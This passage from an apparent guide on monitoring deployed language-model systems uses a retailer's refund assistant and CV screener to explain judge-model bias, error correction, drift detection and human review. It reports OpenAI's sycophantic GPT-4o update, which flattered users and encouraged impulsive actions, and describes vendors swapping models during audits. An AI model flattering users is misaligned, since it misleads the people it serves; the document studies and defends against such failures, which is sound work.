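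Tone is a more relevant problem for the retailer's judge than answer order. Judge models are best known for preferring whichever answer comes first, but the retailer's judge grades one conversation at a time, so this bias would not affect it. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) also found that judges from 2026 hardly change their verdict when two answers swap places. The same researchers tested typed decision models, cheaper judges that return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. When they rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Ordinary judge models were less biased, but they also made mistakes on the same prompts. Refund conversations are full of anger and apologies, so the retailer should take fifty graded conversations, change only the tone, and see whether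 the grades change.

Repeating the grading or adding a second judge does not reliably guard against grading errors. Norman and colleagues found two judges that gave almost the same verdicts on every run while clearly favouring one position, so a stable grade can be consistently wrong. *PromptOps* notes that judges tend to favour text from their own model family, and that choosing a more capable judge does not remove such biases. A judge from another supplier may avoid this bias, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across suppliers, so two judges that agree may be making the same mistake.

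### Correcting for the judge's errors

Suppose the judge flags 6.5% of the month's conversations as failures. The true rate depends on two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, here 0.80. Specificity is the share of sound conversations that it passes, here 0.95. The flagged share, q, consists of the failures it catches plus its false alarms:

q = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

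Solving for the true failure rate gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the retailer's numbers, this is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.75 = 0.02. Only 2% of conversations fail, less than a third of what the judge reported. The counts show why:

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Sound conversations | 2,450 | 46,550 | 49,000 |
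| Total | 3,250 | 46,750 | 50,000 |

Only about a quarter of the flags (800 of 3,250) are correct. The judge wrongly flags one sound conversation in twenty, but sound conversations outnumber failures 49 to 1. Raising specificity to 0.99 would cut the false alarms to 490 and make 62% of the flags correct.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for diagnostic and screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for judge models, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it for a failure rate, as here. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use it to estimate the share of correct answers, so their "sensitivity" refers to correct answers and "specificity" to wrong ones. A team that copies their code to estimate failures has to swap these two values.

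The retailer learns the judge's sensitivity and specificity by comparing its verdicts with people's on a calibration set, and uncertainty in those figures carries over into the result. Lee and colleagues give a formula for its variance:

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + p² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

Here n is the number of conversations the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of sound and failed conversations in the calibration set. With n = 50,000, m₀ = 300 and m₁ = 100, the 95% margin of error is about 3.2 percentage points, so the interval around the corrected estimate of 2% runs from 0 to about 5%.

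This is worse than using no judge and having people grade 600 random conversations, which gives an interval from 1.1% to 3.5%. Almost all the uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's specificity, because a small error in the false-alarm rate applies to the 98% of conversations that are sound. To match the precision of the 600 human grades, the calibration set would need about 2,800 sound conversations. The correction works better when failures are common, as they often are on benchmarks. At the retailer's failure rate, the judge is more useful for finding failures than for counting them, since a flagged conversation is about twelve times as likely to be a failure as a random one.

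The correction can also fail completely. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that errors grow as the denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, approaches zero. The denominator is 0.75 for the retailer's judge. In one of the paper's tests, on biology questions, it was 0.38 for a judge grading one model's answers and 0.09 for the same judge grading another's. Reusing one model's calibration for the other can reverse a comparison, so that the better model appears worse with high confidence. The retailer should therefore recalibrate the judge whenever the model behind the assistant changes. If the judge flags nothing, the formula with these error rates gives −6.7%, which only shows that the judge no longer behaves as it did during calibration.

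A calibration set needs enough real failures to measure the judge's sensitivity, and 600 random conversations contain only about twelve. The retailer can add failures found through complaints, but not those found through the judge's flags, because including failures the judge already caught would inflate its measured sensitivity.

### Using a small human sample to correct a large machine-graded one

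Prediction-powered inference starts from the human grades and uses the judge only to adjust them. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes it as combining a small labelled sample with predictions on a large unlabelled one. In the version Fiedler gives,

estimate = human failure rate in the sample + λ × (judge's flag rate on all conversations − judge's flag rate in the sample)

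Suppose people grade 600 random conversations and fail 14, or 2.33%. The judge flags 7.5% of the same 600 but only 6.5% of all 50,000. Flagged conversations are overrepresented in the sample, so the human figure is probably a little high. λ sets how much of this 1-point gap to subtract. For a judge with the retailer's error rates, the best λ is about 0.24, which gives a corrected failure rate of 2.33% − 0.24 × 1% ≈ 2.1%.

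The judge's false alarms do not bias this estimate, because they appear in both flag rates and cancel out on average, but they limit how much precision the judge adds. With this judge, 600 human grades become as informative as about 730. If λ were 1, as in the original form of the method, the judge's noise would make the estimate less precise than one based on the human grades alone. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.995 would make the same 600 grades as informative as about 2,000. Sharpening a criterion until the judge rarely raises a false alarm therefore reduces useless flags and makes the estimate more precise.

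Researchers disagree about which method is safer. Fiedler found in simulations that the results of prediction-powered inference worsen less when the judge is poor. Lee and colleagues object that it becomes biased when the human-graded sample differs from the conversations it is meant to represent. The older correction avoids this bias if the judge's error rates stay the same. Both are right under their own assumptions. The retailer can remove Lee and colleagues' objection by choosing its human sample at random from the month it wants to measure. But it can't guarantee that its judge is as accurate in Finnish as in English, or in December as in June, so prediction-powered inference is the better choice for a team in this position.

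### Repeating and rewording the same case

A live sample contains each conversation once, so it can't show whether the assistant would have given the same answer a minute later or to a customer who phrased the question differently. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 families of four closely related questions, all easy for people, and put each question to 18 models six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their average chance of getting all four questions in a family right four times each was 85.8%.

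If errors fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would complete 16 tries without a mistake only about 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on every try, and half from questions that it sometimes got right. Repeating a question reveals the second kind of error, but finding the first kind requires rewording it. In most of the question families where a leading model made mistakes, it did so on just one of the four wordings, so a team that tests only one has a good chance of picking one that the model answers correctly.

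These percentages don't apply to refunds, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and the models had no tools or system prompt. In 8% of the wrong answers, though, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of noticing the changed detail. A shop's assistant might make the same mistake when the returns period is longer than usual over Christmas.

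The retailer can take fifty graded conversations, write three rewordings of each, and run every version six times on a copy of the assistant that can't send payments. Fixed rules can grade most of these 1,200 runs if staff record the correct decision in advance. "I got this kettle as a present" and "my sister bought me this kettle" should lead to the same refund. If the same wording succeeds four times out of six, two customers with the same rights may get different answers, and moving the deadline check into ordinary code will help more than rewriting the prompt. If one wording always fails, the prompt or the policy page probably needs to cover it. The screener needs the same test, with CVs that describe the same experience in different words.

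### Monitoring by capability

All these checks concern one task. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025), Kellogg, Ye and colleagues propose that hospitals organise monitoring around capabilities that many tasks share, such as summarising, translating or extracting information. They argue that a conventional model that predicts sepsis learns from one population of patients and gets worse as that population changes, so hospitals monitor each model separately. A language model is not trained on one population for one task. It uses the same ability to summarise for discharge notes, consultation records and patient instructions, so a weakness in that ability may show up in all three.

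They imagine a hospital where each of these tasks occasionally omits information. The omissions are too rare to form a pattern in any one task, but combining the cases reveals that they occur when the input exceeds a certain length. Combining samples also makes a rare fault more likely to appear. If a fault affects 0.3% of summaries, a sample of 200 has a 45% chance of containing at least one faulty summary, while three such samples together have an 84% chance.

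The proposal has little other support. The hospital example is invented, and the paper reports no trial. The argument also depends on models failing at similar tasks together. *Humanity's First Exam* found that even within a family of near-identical questions, a model's failure on one only weakly predicted failure on the others, which gives some reason to doubt this. Kellogg and colleagues expect that very high-risk uses will still need their own monitoring, and that one fix won't always work for every task.

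The retailer can test the idea with little extra work. It can keep its criteria for each task and add a column to the grading sheet for the capability involved, such as reading the policy, counting days, translating or summarising. If the assistant miscounts days since delivery and the screener miscounts years of experience, the two entries will appear side by side.

Kellogg and colleagues also recommend a two-tier system in which judge models screen everything and people review the flagged cases, with regular human checks on the judge. Those checks must include conversations that the judge passed. In the retailer's example, people who read only the flagged conversations would miss the 200 failures among the 46,750 that the judge passed.

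### Acting on the result and recording it

The retailer should decide how it will respond to each result before it sees the grades, because a manager who has just read "2.1%" can easily decide that this is acceptable. For example, it might decide to contact the customer and pay the refund after any wrong refusal, and to send any group with a failure rate above 5% to staff until a new version passes. Gift returns, with a failure rate of 20%, would go to staff that day.

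Somebody also has to check that a bad grade reaches a person who can act on it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the release gate reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few hard-coded checks. None of the judge's 125 notes could have stopped a release, because nobody had connected the scores to the gate. The retailer can test its own setup by putting an obviously wrong conversation into a batch and seeing whether anyone gets an alert.

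The audit file contains the list from which software drew the sample and the random seed, the number that makes the software pick the same conversations again. It also contains the version of the criteria, each grade with the grader's name, the judge's model version and instructions, the calculation with its confidence interval, the decision, and the number of any change that results. The file for the May audit behind the kettle refund would list CH-88, so an auditor could check whether wrong refusals of gifts fell in June.

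### Monitoring duties under Article 72

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to do this kind of checking. According to *Article 72* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, the provider must set up and document a post-market monitoring system in proportion to the technology and its risks. The provider must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use them to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also examine how the system interacts with other AI systems. The technical documentation must include a written monitoring plan.

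The duty covers the retailer's screener but not its assistant. If the retailer had bought the screener, the vendor would probably ask the retailer for data. Like the right to an explanation, Article 72 is outside the chapter that lawmakers postponed, but providers of recruitment tools have no requirements to measure compliance against until 2 December 2027.

Article 72 does not specify a sample size, an interval or an acceptable error rate. The original Act would have had the Commission impose a binding template for the plan. The European Parliament and Council replaced it in July 2026 with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers could fit monitoring to their own organisation. If the Commission keeps to that date, providers will have three months to use it. The retailer can start without it, with criteria such as these:

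| Screener criterion | How to check it | How often |
|---|---|---|
| A repeat run gives the same CV a score within 5 points | Score 100 CVs six times each | Monthly, and after any change |
| Changing only the applicant's name from a man's to a woman's doesn't change the score | Score 300 pairs and compare | Monthly, and after any change |
| Any qualification the screener reports as missing is missing from the CV | A recruiter reads 300 random CVs | Quarterly |

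None of these criteria shows whether the screener picks the right people. The retailer never sees how rejected applicants would have done the job, and it only learns how its hires perform months later.

The survey by Rao and colleagues drew on 87 papers and on workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten US agencies. A central problem in it is the lack of a known right answer, since reliable labels for live data are often late, expensive or unavailable. Participants also asked how to set a baseline and how large a deviation should trigger action, a question Vasarhelyi left open for telephone bills. They said human reviewers struggle to keep up when a product grows quickly, comprehensive monitoring is expensive, and detailed logs threaten users' privacy. Rao and colleagues counted topics but didn't rank them by difficulty, and the workshops took place in spring 2025,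 before many of today's agents existed.

Sampling makes it less costly to check outputs at scale, since 30 hours of grading a month give a usable estimate for 50,000 conversations. It doesn't help when graders don't yet know the right answer. They can check most refund cases against a returns policy within minutes, but a hospital that uses a model to suggest diagnoses may wait months to find out which ones were wrong.

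## Noticing when the model or its behaviour changes

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs or behaviour, whether or not anyone intended it. The retailer has to notice drift between audits, find its cause and be able to go back to a version that worked. The usual causes are these:

| What changes | Example | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | Replies become longer overnight | Pin a dated version |
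| The supplier retires a version | The pinned version stops working in March | Test a successor months earlier |
| A colleague edits the system prompt | "Keep replies short" makes the assistant omit the refund deadline | Run a fixed test set before release |
| Documents change | The Christmas returns policy replaces the usual one | Rerun the test set after each edit |
| The supplier's servers develop a fault | One reply in a hundred contains garbled text | Rerun the test set daily on the live service |
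| Different people use the system | Gift returns triple in January | Track each group separately |

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) describe three public incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Grok's developer blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. Withdrawing a model can also cause problems. VentureBeat reported in August 2025 that OpenAI was restoring access to older models such as GPT-4o a day after launching GPT-5. A retailer can't count on its supplier to restore a withdrawn model.

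A change in the mix of customers can look like a fault in the assistant. In the earlier sampling example, gift returns made up 4% of conversations and failed 20% of the time, and the overall failure rate was 1.9%. If gift returns rise to 12% of conversations in January and the share of ordinary questions falls by the same amount, the overall failure rate rises to about 3.5%, even though the assistant treats each type of customer as it did before. The retailer can see this only if it reports each group's failure rate separately.

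### Pinning, testing and releasing in stages

Suppliers typically let customers pin a version by using a dated name that should always lead to the same model. Pinning prevents surprise updates, but it doesn't prevent faults on the supplier's servers, and pinned versions eventually expire. The retailer should put the retirement date in a calendar and set an alert for any reply with a different version name. It should also pin the judge model, because a judge that becomes stricter makes an unchanged assistant look worse.

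A fixed test set is a collection of saved conversations with known correct outcomes, such as the 400 gift returns that the retailer ran before releasing version 41 of its prompt. Because the inputs stay the same, a change in the results cannot come from a change in customers. If the live failure rate rises while the test results hold steady, the retailer should first check whether its customers have changed. If both get worse, it can rerun the set with last month's prompt and documents. If the results then recover, the retailer's own edits are probably the cause; otherwise, the supplier probably changed something. The retailer should hide some of the cases from the people who write the prompts, who will otherwise tune the prompt to the test.

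In shadow running, the new version receives copies of live requests while the old version keeps answering customers. The retailer logs the new version's replies and disconnects that version's payment tool. Staff can then read the conversations where the two versions disagree. Shadow running can't show how customers would have reacted to the new version, since each customer's next message responds to the old version's reply. It also roughly doubles what the retailer pays to run the model.

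The next step is to release the new version to a small share of customers, for instance 5%, and to keep each customer on the same version throughout. At the retailer, this is about 83 conversations a day. A share this small limits the damage but also slows detection, so one afternoon without visible problems is very little evidence that the version is ready for everyone.

Rollback means returning to the previous version. The retailer needs to keep that version complete, with its prompt, documents, settings and filters, and to practise restoring it. Rollback is impossible once the supplier has retired the old model, which is another reason to change models well before the deadline.

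### Why daily significance tests raise false alarms

Suppose the retailer compares each day's failure rate with the baseline and raises an alarm whenever the difference is statistically significant at the 5% level. If nothing has changed, each check still has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over 30 independent checks, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 0.79.

A team that gets a false alarm most months will soon stop investigating alarms. Adding each day's results to a running total and testing it every evening doesn't solve the problem, because each test is another chance of a false alarm. The retailer could require stronger evidence each day by testing at a significance level of 0.05/30, or about 0.17%. This keeps the monthly risk of a false alarm under 5%, but it makes real changes harder to detect and only works if the retailer fixes the number of checks in advance.

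### A running score that allows daily checks

A sequential test lets the retailer check after every conversation. Suppose its baseline failure rate is 2% and it wants to know if the rate has doubled to 4%. It starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each randomly chosen, graded conversation:

- after a failure, multiply the score by 0.04/0.02 = 2
- after a pass, multiply it by 0.96/0.98 ≈ 0.98
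- if the score reaches 20, raise the alarm

Each multiplier is the probability of the result at a 4% failure rate divided by its probability at a 2% failure rate. One failure doubles the score, and about 34 passes halve it again.

| Conversations graded | Failures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 4 | 2.2 |
| 380 | 8 | 0.1 |
| 380 | 15 | 17.7 |
| 380 | 16 | 36, so the alarm has gone off |

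The threshold of 20 comes from treating the score as a gambler's money. If the failure rate is still 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 0.04 + 0.96 = 1, so the game is fair. A gambler who starts with £1 in a fair game and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding £20. This result, called Ville's inequality, holds however long the game lasts, so the risk of a false alarm stays at or below 5% even if the retailer checks the score every day for years.

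If the rate really has doubled, the logarithm of the score grows on average by

0.04 × ln 2 + 0.96 × ln(0.96/0.98) ≈ 0.0079

per conversation. The alarm requires ln 20 ≈ 3.0, so it takes roughly 380 conversations, or slightly more because the score usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it. Some runs will take twice as long. With people grading 600 conversations a month, 380 takes 19 days, in which the doubled rate would harm about 630 additional customers. For a fixed rule that checks every conversation, 380 take less than six hours. In a 5% release, they take about five days if the retailer grades them all.

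The guarantee depends on an accurate baseline. With these multipliers, the score tends to rise whenever the true rate exceeds about 2.9%. The earlier sample of 600 conversations could not rule out a rate as high as 3.5%, so a retailer that took its 2% from that sample alone might get an alarm when nothing had changed. Several months of grades give a safer baseline.

A long period without faults makes the next one slower to detect. After 600 ordinary conversations, the score will typically have fallen to about 0.02, and a new fault then takes more than 800 conversations to raise it to 20. Page's CUSUM chart, published in 1954, avoids this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. With the same multipliers and threshold, it detects a doubling in about 300 conversations on average. But the retailer loses the 5% lifetime guarantee and should expect a false alarm every five or six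 months at 600 grades a month. CUSUM is probably still the better choice for a permanent monitor.

### Testing for a shift in behaviour

The running score needs a pass or a fail and a specific rate to fear. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, extend the gambling idea to behaviours measured on a scale, such as how toxic a reply is or how good a translation is. Their test sends the same prompts to a baseline model and the current one, and a scoring program gives each reply a value between 0 and 1. A small neural network, φ, learns from earlier batches which values are typical of which model. For each new prompt, the test multiplies the gambler's money by

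(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε

where b is the value for the baseline's reply and b′ the value for the current model's. If the network gives the first 0.3 and the second 0.1, and ε is 0, the money grows by 20%. If the models behave alike, the network cannot win consistently, and the alarm at 20 again keeps false alarms below 5%. The network must place its bet before seeing the new replies, so it trains only on past ones.

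The tolerance, ε, sets how much change to accept. Any value above zero makes every bet slightly unfavourable, so only a shift larger than ε can make money. In a translation test, Richter and colleagues set ε to the difference that rewording the prompt made to Llama 3's output. They then compared Llama 3 with Aya 23, a better translator, and the test detected the change in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 samples. As this result shows, a detected shift can be an improvement. The retailer could choose its tolerance in the same way, by measuring how much the model's output differs between two equally acceptable versions of its system prompt.

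For toxicity, the researchers gradually removed the safety training from three models. With up to 2,000 samples, the test detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions of Llama 3, and it needed fewer samples for larger changes. When they compared each model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5%. The test isn't designed to find a backdoor that changes behaviour only on rare inputs, and it requires a reliable way to score the behaviour. It also needs replies from the baseline, so the retailer should save a large batch before the supplier retires the old version.

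### Checking whether an interface serves the model it names

Many companies reach a model through an endpoint, a network address that may belong to a reseller or cloud provider instead of the developer. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a way to check whether an endpoint serves the advertised model. The auditor sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, then counts how many characters in the replies match, position by position. If replies from different sources match less often than replies from the same source, the endpoint is probably running something else. With about ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it caught a typical alteration about three times in four.

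In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. One endpoint was about as far from the published model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Those services have changed since, but each audit took less than $1, so the study showed that a customer could cheaply check whether an endpoint matched the published model.

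Later tests are cheap enough to run every hour. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints hourly for over four months and recorded the log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible first token. They found 37 suspected changes, none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. However, the method needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large marketplace returned them. The suspected changes remain unconfirmed. Two of the four providers they contacted didn't reply, and the other two wouldn't share details.

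*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method from the same group that needs only the model's replies. The researchers look for prompts where two first words are almost exactly equally likely. At the lowest temperature, such a prompt might produce "Yes" half the time and "Sure" the other half. Even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, so that only one of the words appears. Three replies to one prompt would agree by chance a quarter of the time, so the researchers used up to five prompts and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days.

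Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints changed. The provider's changelog confirmed one case, in which requests for an old Mistral model began going to an entirely different model with twice as many parameters. The method fails when the provider hides the model's reasoning, because the auditor can't see the first word. It also doesn't show whether a change matters to customers. The retailer can run the refund test set whenever the method detects a change.

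Deliberate model substitution is mainly a worry for companies that buy through an unofficial reseller. *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller with the official service using questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. It caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller meaningful money and wrongly flagged none of the 16 honest endpoints. But with so few honest endpoints tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 17%. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the risk of false alarms by allowing for the many legitimate ways to serve one model. It met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints and needs only a few hundred requests to detect a provider that swaps the model in 10% of cases.

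Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which tested unofficial resellers, warns that a pass does not certify faithful service, because the test covers only the samples the auditor collected. A dishonest seller might also recognise the auditor. In a workshop paper that preceded the behavioural-shift test, Richter, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) describe a vendor that swaps in a well-behaved model during an audit and removes it afterwards. They propose that auditors pose as ordinary customers. The retailer can easily do this by mixing test cases into its normal traffic, where a saved query about a gift return attracts less attention than a prompt containing only the letter "x".

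### OpenAI's sycophantic update, April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the combined changes weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery.

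Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new version generally looked good. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small random group and compares the results. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. No launch test measured it either, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave the test results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the new version.

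The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The company has since said it will treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the metrics look good, and will test for sycophancy before launches.

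The A/B test failed because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery. The retailer could make the same mistake by judging a new version on customer satisfaction, since an assistant that grants every refund will score very well. It also needs a measure that gets worse when the assistant is too generous, such as the share of refunds that the policy didn't allow. It should let an experienced tester with a specific worry delay a release for a few days while someone turns that worry into test cases. OpenAI also reported that more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, which made flattery more dangerous.

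### Anthropic's three serving faults, August and September 2025

In Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the models stayed the same and the systems that ran them went wrong.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Worse replies for 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and for 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | 4 September; complete on Anthropic's own platforms and Google Cloud by 16 September |
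| A wrong setting corrupted the choice of words | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| New code exposed a bug in a compiler, which translates programs for a particular chip | 25 or 26 August (the account gives both) | The most probable word sometimes dropped out | 4 September for Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Opus 3 |

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints and did not open an investigation until late August. Its evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often reaches the right final answer despite an isolated mistake. The three faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. On 29 August,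 a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers made the first fault much worse. Complaints jumped that day, but nobody immediately connected them to the change.

Pinning a version would not have protected the retailer, because the version name never changed. The running score would probably have missed the misrouting too. Even if every misrouted reply (0.8% of the total) had failed a criterion, the failure rate would have risen from 2% to only about 2.8%, just below the level at which the score tends to climb. But the routing was "sticky", so a customer who reached a wrong server was likely to return to it. Counting customers with several bad replies in one conversation could therefore have revealed the fault. A simple rule that flags unexpected alphabets would have caught the second fault within hours, and Anthropic has added such a check.

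The company also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. The retailer should likewise keep running its test set on its own production system, because a separate test environment may use different servers. It should also subscribe to its supplier's status page, but not rely on it for a diagnosis. The first notice in OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), posted on 27 October, listed three affected parts of the programming interface but gave no cause.

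### Two cases from 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar episode in spring 2026, this time caused by changes to Claude Code, the programming agent that the company built around the model. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort to make it faster, then reversed the decision on 7 April after users complained. On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once after an hour's inactivity, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, so Claude repeatedly lost the reasons for its earlier actions. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April. On 16 April, it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words in most cases, and it withdrew the instruction four days later.

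That instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations run during the investigation showed a 3% drop on one of them. If that means the share of tasks completed fell from 80% to 77%, a team would need about 2,900 independent test runs per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The caching bug got through code reviews, automated tests and staff use, partly because an unrelated internal experiment made it hard to reproduce. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on every change to this system prompt, releases risky changes gradually, and wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public.

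Outsiders saw much of this in their own records. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, a user, analysed 6,852 of her Claude Code session files and found that the agent had moved from researching a problem first to editing code straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything she reported, but the symptoms match closely. The retailer could analyse its own logs in the same way, for example by measuring how often the assistant looks up an order before it answers.

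Customers who used Anthropic's models directly through its programming interface were not affected. The retailer's position is closer to Anthropic's than to theirs, because it also combines a model with a prompt, settings and code that colleagues keep adjusting. They may not think to test an edit as small as adding "Keep replies short" to the prompt.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a much slower drift. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, and it rose further in later versions. No evaluation score fell sharply, and each use was harmless on its own. Investigators traced the habit to a training signal that rewarded metaphors about creatures in an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", and the habit had spread from there to ordinary replies.

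A team that compares each version only with the one before it can miss a change like this, because every step looks small. The retailer should also compare each new version's replies with saved replies from a year ago, and have somebody read a few dozen side by side.

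## Choosing which outputs and actions a person must approve

Staff can check only a small share of the assistant's 50,000 monthly conversations before the customer sees the result. The retailer should use that time where a mistake would do serious harm, where nobody could undo it, and where mistakes happen often enough for a reviewer to find some. It can start by listing what its two systems produce and do, in euros, with a refund limit of €200 to match the £200 limit in its UK shop:

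| Output or action | Cases a month | Worst likely result | Can the retailer undo it? | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about delivery, stock and opening hours | 35,000 | A wasted trip | Usually | Over the loop: a manager reviews audit results |
| Ordinary returns up to €200 | 12,800 | A wrong payment or refusal | Only if someone notices | On the loop: a supervisor watches totals and can pause payments |
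| Gift returns | 2,000 | A wrong refusal | Only if the customer complains | In the loop until the audits improve |
| Refunds above €200 | 200 | A loss of several hundred euros | Rarely | In the loop |
| Questions about product safety | 40 | Injury or fire | No | In the loop |
| Low scores for job applicants | 300 | A lost chance of a job | Not once someone else has the job | In the loop: a recruiter decides |

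Some mistakes are harder to undo than they look. The retailer can pay a wrongly refused customer the next day, but only if the customer complains, and many people won't argue over €35.

### When review pays for itself

Let p be the chance that an output is wrong, L the loss if a wrong output goes through, c the cost of one review, and d the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong output. Without review, the expected loss per case is p × L. With review, the retailer pays c every time and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. Review is cheaper when

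c + p × (1 − d) × L < p × L,

which simplifies to

p × d × L > c.

Suppose a wrong decision costs €200, reviewers catch 60% of wrong decisions, and a review costs €3 (six minutes at €30 an hour). Review then saves money on average when the chance of error exceeds 3 / (0.6 × 200), or 2.5%. If reviewers catch only 30%, the threshold rises to 5%.

Teams can easily overestimate d, the share of errors a reviewer catches. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected commands from the company's programming agent. In each session, the researchers replaced the command in one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If a missed error loses €200, a €3 review by someone who catches 13.6% of errors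 is worth paying for only when more than 11% of cases are wrong. If the reviewer catches 5%, more than 30% of cases must be wrong.

The retailer's staff may do much better than the testers, who worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic check. But the retailer can't assume 60% without measuring it.

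L should include the customer's loss as well as the retailer's. If the retailer counts only its own money, every wrong refusal looks like a gain of €200, and the formula never justifies checking a refusal.

The retailer can also use the formula to set its refund limits. In the audit sample, 20% of gift returns and 3% of other returns failed. With the same reviewers, checking a gift return pays for itself if the item costs more than 3 / (0.20 × 0.6), or €25. For other returns, the threshold is about €167. Some of those failures were probably wrong deadlines, which cost less than the item. The existing limit of €200 therefore seems about right for ordinary returns but far too high for gifts.

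Reviewers sometimes overrule correct decisions too. If they overrule 2% of correct decisions and each such mistake costs €50, this adds almost €1 to the cost of a review and raises the 2.5% threshold to 3.3%.

### Checking that the staff exist

Gift returns make up 4% of conversations, so sending them all to a person means 2,000 cases a month. At six minutes each, they take 200 hours, or about 1.3 full-time jobs. The large refunds and safety questions add another 24 hours.

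If gift returns triple in January, reviewing them will take 600 hours. With the same staff, each case would get two minutes instead of six, and reviewers would probably catch fewer errors in the month when customers need them most. The retailer therefore needs to decide in advance which cases to leave unreviewed when the queue grows. It can rank cases by p × d × L per minute of review and work down the list until the hours run out. When hours are short, reviewing a low-ranked case costs more than €3, because it takes time away from a higher-ranked one.

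It may be enough for staff to review only approvals or only refusals. The May audit found that the assistant had wrongly refused gift returns, so it could grant refunds on its own and send only its refusals to staff. If it would refuse 600 of the 2,000 requests, review would take 60 hours instead of 200. Auditors would then need to use the monthly sample to check whether the assistant grants too many refunds.

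### Where cost reasoning has to stop

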